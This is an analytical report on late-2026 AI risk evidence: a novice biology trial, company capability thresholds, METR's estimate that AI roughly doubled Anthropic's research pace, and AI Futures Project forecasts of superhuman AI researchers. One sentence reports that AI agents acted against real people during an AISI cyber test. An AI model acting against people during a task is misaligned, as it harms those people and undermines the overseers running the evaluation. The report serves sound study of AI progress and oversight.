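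Several things may explain why the models did not help more. They often gave wrong details for the DNA assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

The trial was easier in some ways than what a real attacker would face, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one complete project. They also warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

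The age of the models is another serious limit. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the researchers published their results six months later. By December 2026, every model in the trial was at least fifteen months old. The results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but little evidence about current models.

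### Company thresholds for biology

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. It tested Mythos Preview separately for each. In September 2026, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

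The novice trial does not contradict the first judgement, since Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than the models in the trial. It has even less bearing on the second, because the participants were beginners following established procedures, whereas someone trying to develop a new weapon would more likely be a trained scientist who wanted help with research.

OpenAI also considers its models less dangerous in biology than in cyberattacks. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology, one level below Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change".

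The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. The cyber results support his doubt. Every OpenAI model that AISI had reported testing on Zero Energy failed until GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded every time, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier failures. Biology might change more gradually because laboratory work is slow and depends on manual skill, but that is less reassuring if the person using the model already has the skill.

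### How much notice the tests give

Most of these tests cannot start until a model exists, so they usually give little notice. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before OpenAI released it on 17 November. AISI tested the model on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November and published the result two weeks after the release.

Testing can also stop at a bad time. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The evaluations were still paused when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

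Over the next two years, these tests will probably be better at showing what the newest models can already do than at predicting when a later one will cross a threshold. For cyberattacks, the more pressing forecast is how soon the ability will spread. AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. If they do, attackers could remove the safeguards themselves, and AISI's tests with safeguards off would much more closely reflect real use.

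## METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

Cyber and biology tests measure what a model could help someone do once they have access to it. Recursive self-improvement would start earlier, inside the company that built the model, where outsiders can rarely see it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, until then, most of what the public knew about such matters had come from AI companies.

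### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR also received Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to.

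METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

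METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

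Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations. The result surprised METR's own team, which helps METR's credibility. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

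### The evidence for a doubling

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. It compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team thought Anthropic was working about twice as fast, but METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indices combine a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, so they can track progress after individual benchmarks become too easy. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

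That result is based partly on unreleased models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put public and internal models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz says adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The data from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation less likely because they continue along the steeper line.

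The 95% interval leaves out some important uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The wide range reflects Lewis's general objection to benchmark scores, that they rank models without measuring the distance between them. If gaining ten points takes less work near the top of the scale than near the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration. The index alone therefore can't show that Anthropic's pace has doubled, although every variation METR tried pointed to at least some increase.

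When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later speedup look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including competitors' models would distort the comparison. METR could not tell from the scores which explanation was right. The first would favor a figure near 1.4, while the second would leave 1.9 as the better guide to Anthropic.

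Saturation makes all of these estimates less reliable. As models approach perfect scores on a benchmark, the differences between them depend on a few hard questions, some of which may be faulty. METR listed this among the weaknesses of its assessment, and later in November Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Progress on gradable tasks may also carry over poorly to research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running.

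### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR roughly guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Most of the help came from AI working alongside people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI. According to METR, AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training a model, but researchers saw "signs of life".

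Other employees gave different explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, counts eleven researchers quoted in the assessment and notes that two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Larger models could also explain part of the rise. Mythos Preview was much more capable than the Opus models Anthropic released around the same time. A reader's comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that moving to a larger model could produce a one-time gain in AECI. The commenter points out that Claude Opus 4.7 stayed on the old trend, as expected if Mythos Preview had not sped up the rest of Anthropic's work.

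METR replied that it was confident faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which Anthropic started adding chips more quickly. It does not rule out another version that dprkay considers, in which Mythos Preview used about as much computation as the long-run trend implied and the later Opus models used much less. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope, the new slope was about 1.6 times the old one. This would still be a substantial acceleration, but dprkay cautions that the errors are large enough that the pattern could be noise.

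Another possible explanation is that Anthropic got the benefits of a new training method later than OpenAI did. In 2024 OpenAI began training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast. Nobody credited AI assistance, because the AI agents of the time were not good enough. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, Anthropic's scores did not speed up this way until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. If AI had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

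METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but claims that AI has since become the main cause. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this claim, so outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. A better training method that arrived late would probably leave Anthropic's pace in 2027 at about twice the old one, whereas AI assistance should make the pace keep rising as models improve, unless something else holds research back.

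### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace, as METR estimates, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The argument begins with effective compute, which depends on both training computation and algorithms. Researchers directly improve only the algorithms. Suppose effective compute had been doubling six times a year, three times because of more computation and three because of better algorithms. At twice that pace, it would double twelve times a year. If computation still supplied three of those doublings, algorithms would have to supply nine, three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied four of the original six, they would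 now have to supply ten, or 2.5 times as many.

If algorithms supply a share *s* of the growth, doubling the total pace requires them to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. Lifland's growth rates for computation and algorithms imply a share of about 55%, which gives a factor of 2.8. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about how large the speedup is and how much of it comes from AI.

The next step concerns what produces better algorithms. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps only up to a point. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment computation matter equally and combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. If *L* is labour and *C* is computation for experiments, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to:

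*L*^½ × *C*^½

With *C* on its old path, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Diminishing returns raise the necessary speedup further, because a company that goes through the easy improvements twice as fast reaches the hard ones sooner. Growth in staff and chips used to make up for this, but the human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the necessary speedup is about tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

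A tenfold speedup in this sense would produce more research than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The result is very sensitive to the overall speedup. The table applies the same reasoning to other figures METR reported, with algorithms supplying between half and two thirds of growth. It assumes that AI caused the whole speedup and leaves out diminishing returns.

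| Overall speedup | Required speedup in algorithmic progress | Required speedup in labour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

Giving labour and experiments equal weight matters almost as much. Doubling the overall pace would require labour to speed up about four- or fivefold if labour had a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, but 21- to 39-fold if the weights were reversed. Nobody has measured these weights well inside a frontier company. The derivation also assumes that computation for experiments grew at its usual rate, but METR's public finding was about training computation.

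In Cotra's formula, enough labour can also make up for any shortage of chips. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, finds it more plausible that limited computing power would eventually cap the speedup at several times today's pace. A twofold speedup is too far below that cap to be a test of this view. But it is evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour hardly helps unless the supply of chips also grows faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

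Davidson treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A modest rise in ECI seems to have produced much more research labour than Davidson expected, which would strengthen the feedback loop in which better models speed up research. This assumes that AI caused the speedup. If it didn't, Davidson thinks ordinary research effort produces more progress than people had assumed, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

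### What employees say about their own speed

Cotra finds some support in reports from Anthropic's staff. Employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October, and their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR gave the polls very little weight. It is also unclear who voted or how each person estimated how long the work would have taken without AI.

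People have often misjudged how much AI speeds up their work. An earlier METR trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *wunan's shortform* cites that trial as a reason to doubt an Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of more than 3x.

The trial's result is now too old to be strong evidence about current models, and METR has struggled to repeat it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a larger experiment that began in August 2025. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably benefited most from AI, so their absence would make it look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure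 the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once. A randomised trial would be the best check on Anthropic's polls, but it has become harder to run as AI has become more useful.

Outside estimates from early 2026 were much lower than the October polls. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter interpretation of the claim. Under it, a fourfold speedup would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, every hour. The article considered that very unlikely.

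Measures of output have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The 12-fold figure therefore adds little to Cotra's derivation, even though the two numbers are close. The polls could be several times too high without contradicting METR's estimate of the overall pace, because a speedup of 1.4 would need only about a threefold gain in labour.

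### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size of the speedup also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, according to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computation or other inputs.

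Earlier in the year, METR had complained that Anthropic was not looking closely enough at this kind of acceleration. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

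METR said it would probably have rejected the February conclusion if it had seen only the report. Later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and the survey. METR urged Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which would show an acceleration early.

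The next report, in August, focused much more on acceleration, but its public and private versions gave different impressions. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. A commentary on the public report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models had saturated its best tests.

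Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but did not show how close that guess was to the threshold.

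METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies have legal reasons to mention any serious risk in a prospectus, so the phrase is weaker than a forecast, but it went further than the public report had in August.

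Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate supports that view, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the policy requires comparing the current pace with the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. Second, if AI caused only 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast, just short of double. However, the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration within a year.

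A threshold of two is close to the middle of METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so even with eleven weeks of access, METR could not establish whether or when Anthropic had crossed it. The public did not learn that Anthropic might have crossed it until 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date to which METR's review applied. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

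## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for superhuman AI much earlier five days after METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The group has published dated forecasts since April 2025 and explained each change, so outsiders can check how well its methods have worked.

The AI Futures Project's first forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, until the end of 2027. OpenBrain starts using superhuman coders widely in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and that the group wanted to work that out.

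To reach the Superhuman Coder (SC) milestone, an AI company had to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it had human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The forecasting group FutureSearch worked on the same forecast and expected SC years later than the others did, as Schwarz explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to the somewhat easier Automated Coder (AC), and in November 2026 it focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is harder than AC.

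| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecaster | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 |
| April 2025 | SC | Eli Lifland | 2030 |
| April 2025 | SC | FutureSearch | 2033 |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | AC | Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | November 2027 |
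| August 2026 | AC | Brendan Halstead | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | AC | Lifland | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the update's authors | During 2027 |

The change in the last row is bigger than it looks. In August, Lifland did not expect even AC until 2030, but by November thought the harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

### The three stages of the model

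The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The first stage of each simulation ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. In the original version, the forecaster estimated this date by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task that such an AI would need to handle. The model then moved the date later if growth in chips and staff slowed, and earlier if AI was already helping with research.

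The forecaster also had to decide whether the time horizon would grow exponentially or faster. The AI Futures Project preferred faster growth, reasoning that an AI that could beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching to exponential growth moved the forecast for AC back five years, to 2034.

The second stage runs from AC to SAR. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. In the third stage, which ends at superintelligence, AI improves its own successors. The group calls an AI superintelligent if, in almost every kind of intellectual work, its lead over the best people is twice their lead over a typical professional.

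In December Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 60% chance within three years. In the model, faster progress before AC tends to mean faster progress afterwards. Each doubling of uplift took less than 0.7 times as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reached SC in 2027. Evidence that AI is already speeding up research therefore also moves the forecasts for later milestones earlier.

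### Later in December, earlier in April

With Lifland's inputs, the AI 2027 model had predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, or September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model predicted December 2031. The group attributed more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence about AI.

It attributed the five-year difference from the January 2027 date to four changes. A smaller speedup from AI before the superhuman coder (SC) accounted for about two years. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did treating computation for experiments as a limit on research. Updated estimates, mostly of the time horizon, added the remaining year.

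The two-year part of the change came partly from correcting mistakes. The old model left out diminishing returns to research, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder (SC). The group also chose a more pessimistic assumption about that help, which mattered about as much as the bug.

By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster growth on METR's new tasks and the growing usefulness of coding agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone would bring AC forward by about six months, though METR had no new measurements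 of the horizon AC requires.

### Three ways to date full coding automation

In August the group added two alternatives to the time horizon and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland and colleagues thought it was much clearer how much uplift would correspond to AC than how long a time horizon would. They also offered a simple version of the method that anyone can work through by hand.

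An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method subtracts 1 and extrapolates the rest. If *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at AC and *d* the doubling time of "uplift minus one", the wait until AC is:

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for "uplift minus one", and an uplift of 20 at AC. On these estimates, the uplift would rise to 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty. It would reach 20 after about 21 months, in May 2028.

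The table shows what happens to that date when one input changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The two lowest uplifts are the ends of the range from METR's second experiment with software developers. That experiment probably understated how much AI helped, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

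The doubling time came largely from Anthropic's surveys of its employees, whose average estimate of their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but the AI Futures Project argued that this would distort its growth rate much less than its level unless the bias was getting worse. Kokotajlo still used a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower.

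The other new method used revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), so a forecaster could guess the leading company's revenue at AC and convert that to an ECI score. If the guess was ten times current revenue, AC would be 15 points away, or one year at the growth rate the group assumed in August. The group acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

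Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after finding that all three methods gave nearly the same date for AC. The overall forecasts were only about half a year earlier than in April.

### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with real events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI assistants able to use a computer would struggle to find many users.

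Some of AI 2027's predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. But the prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was much too high. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

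Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the April 2025 model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the group's published curve, which contained an error.

By August the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the predictions for mid-2026 had held up less well than those for early 2026. China had not merged its companies' AI projects, although it does in the scenario, and the AI Futures Project did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached OpenBrain's level of security.

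Research uplift was further behind than most other measures, mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of where uplift started. The group explained that it wrote the scenario before METR published its first trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. It had therefore overestimated uplift for early 2025, and now thought uplift had only reached that level late that year.

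This makes the overall grade a weaker guide to when AI will automate research. Revenue and valuations are easy to check, but they give little direct evidence of how much work AI is doing inside a laboratory. In August the group thought AI's speedup of progress was well behind the scenario, but in November it calculated that the speedup had reached the level the scenario predicted for five months later.

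### From METR's estimate to a 1.7-fold acceleration

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's assessment as showing that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures give about that number. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. If AI caused 80% of the extra 14 points, it added about 11 points a year. With AI's contribution alone, the index would have risen by about 26 points a year, 1.7 times the old rate.

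METR's plausible range for the overall speedup was 1.3 to 3. If AI's share is still 80%, its contribution would be between 1.24 and 2.6. The lower figure is only slightly above the 1.2 that the AI Futures Project used for May 2026 in one of its November forecasts.

### The November methods

The authors used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
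| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate and that automation does not speed it up any further. It still gives a date in 2027, because the recent rate is well above the historical one. The method gives an earlier or a later date depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

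Each additional ECI point has recently multiplied uplift by more than the previous point did, and the ECI-based method extends this trend. It predicts SAR in December 2027 if employees' past estimates are accurate. If AI instead gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speedup happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the method predicts SAR in July 2027.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep AI research accelerating. The forecast based on employees' estimates is the latest in the table. The authors think an exponential trend may be too conservative for this forecast, but that employees may overstate how much AI helps them.

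The earliest date comes from filtering the full model's simulations. The AI Futures Project kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and half of these reached SAR by February 2027. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the filter also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, SAR came later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

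The authors gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028, which leaves little time between SAR and TED-AI. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A 35% chance of TED-AI by then would mean that, if SAR arrives by the end of 2027, there is a 50% chance that TED-AI does too. A 65% chance of TED-AI would raise that to about 93%.

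### The November surprise as a test of the model

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, assigned a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. If METR's estimate is right, either an unlikely outcome occurred or the model was wrong, and the authors concluded that the model was wrong. They examined changes to its inputs and structure but could not settle on an explanation, and they called the analysis highly preliminary.

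The most likely source of error is the estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all of the coding. The group cut this estimate in December 2025, which delayed its forecast for SC by about two years. It was right to fix the errors in its old model, but METR's evidence suggests that the new model underestimates this early help.

METR's estimate could also be too high. Suppose someone trusted the August model and gave a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7. If METR was ten times as likely to report its estimate when the true speedup was that large as when it was smaller, that person should raise the chance to only about 29%. To accept the 1.7-fold figure as a starting point, the group had to consider METR's evidence much stronger than that, or stop trusting its own model's estimate of early acceleration.

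This also makes February 2027 the least convincing of the November dates. If the group ran 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 400 would match the 1.7-fold speedup, and those would match because their inputs happened to be extreme. If something the model leaves out actually caused the speedup, those simulations could have the right speedup in November but the wrong growth afterwards. The simpler methods avoid this problem, and most of them give dates in the second half of 2027.

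### Objections and replies

The AI Futures Project calls METR's assessment its biggest single source of evidence, but 凤凰网 noted that the public version omits the evidence behind METR's claim that training computation did not explain the acceleration. The project's forecasters reply that many other factors also influenced them. They say their quick update may contain modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

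Much of the other evidence also comes from Anthropic, including the employee surveys and the data on automated tasks. If something unusual about Anthropic explains the acceleration, such as a training method it adopted late, several of the November methods could be wrong for the same reason. Cotra argued separately that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But she used the same METR assessment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her argument before it was published.

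The agreement among the August methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors chose many of the inputs by judgement and admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

Changes in definition make the updates harder to compare. Until August, the forecasters had not agreed whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They then decided to assume that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, which may have made some forecasts earlier without any new evidence about AI. That decision cannot explain why Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved from the end of 2028 into 2027 in November, because both forecasts used the same assumption.

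In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, arguing that small errors in measuring an acceleration can change the date a lot. He also thought forecasters should have revised their dates months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

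FutureSearch's disagreement is much larger. In 2025 it accepted the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI would master short, well-defined research tasks, but expected the remaining steps to SC to take about three years longer. The biggest difference, about fourteen months, concerned work without automatic feedback. Schwarz argued that if a project takes people six months, developers may need about that long to produce training examples or check an AI's results. The AI Futures Project thought that progress on longer tasks would solve much of this problem, but conceded that rapid progress on easily scored tasks had affected the real world less than it expected.

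In April 2026, FutureSearch acknowledged in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that much of the scenario now looked close to reality, but it moved its forecast for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. METR's assessment came seven months later, but a speedup measured mostly on gradable tasks does not address FutureSearch's main objection, which is about work that nobody can grade quickly.

A similar problem affects the forecast for TED-AI. Earlier in the month, Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, but argued that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that surpassed every AI researcher might still need data from other fields to surpass the experts there, and gathering it could take time. Tadepalli also suspected that more computation for experiments had caused part of Anthropic's speedup.

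The AI Futures Project had already called its model's conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Lifland still expected progress after AC to be faster than the model predicted. To allow for delays the model might have missed, Halstead set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of simulations. In those simulations, TED-AI could arrive before 2028 only if AC arrived by mid-2027.

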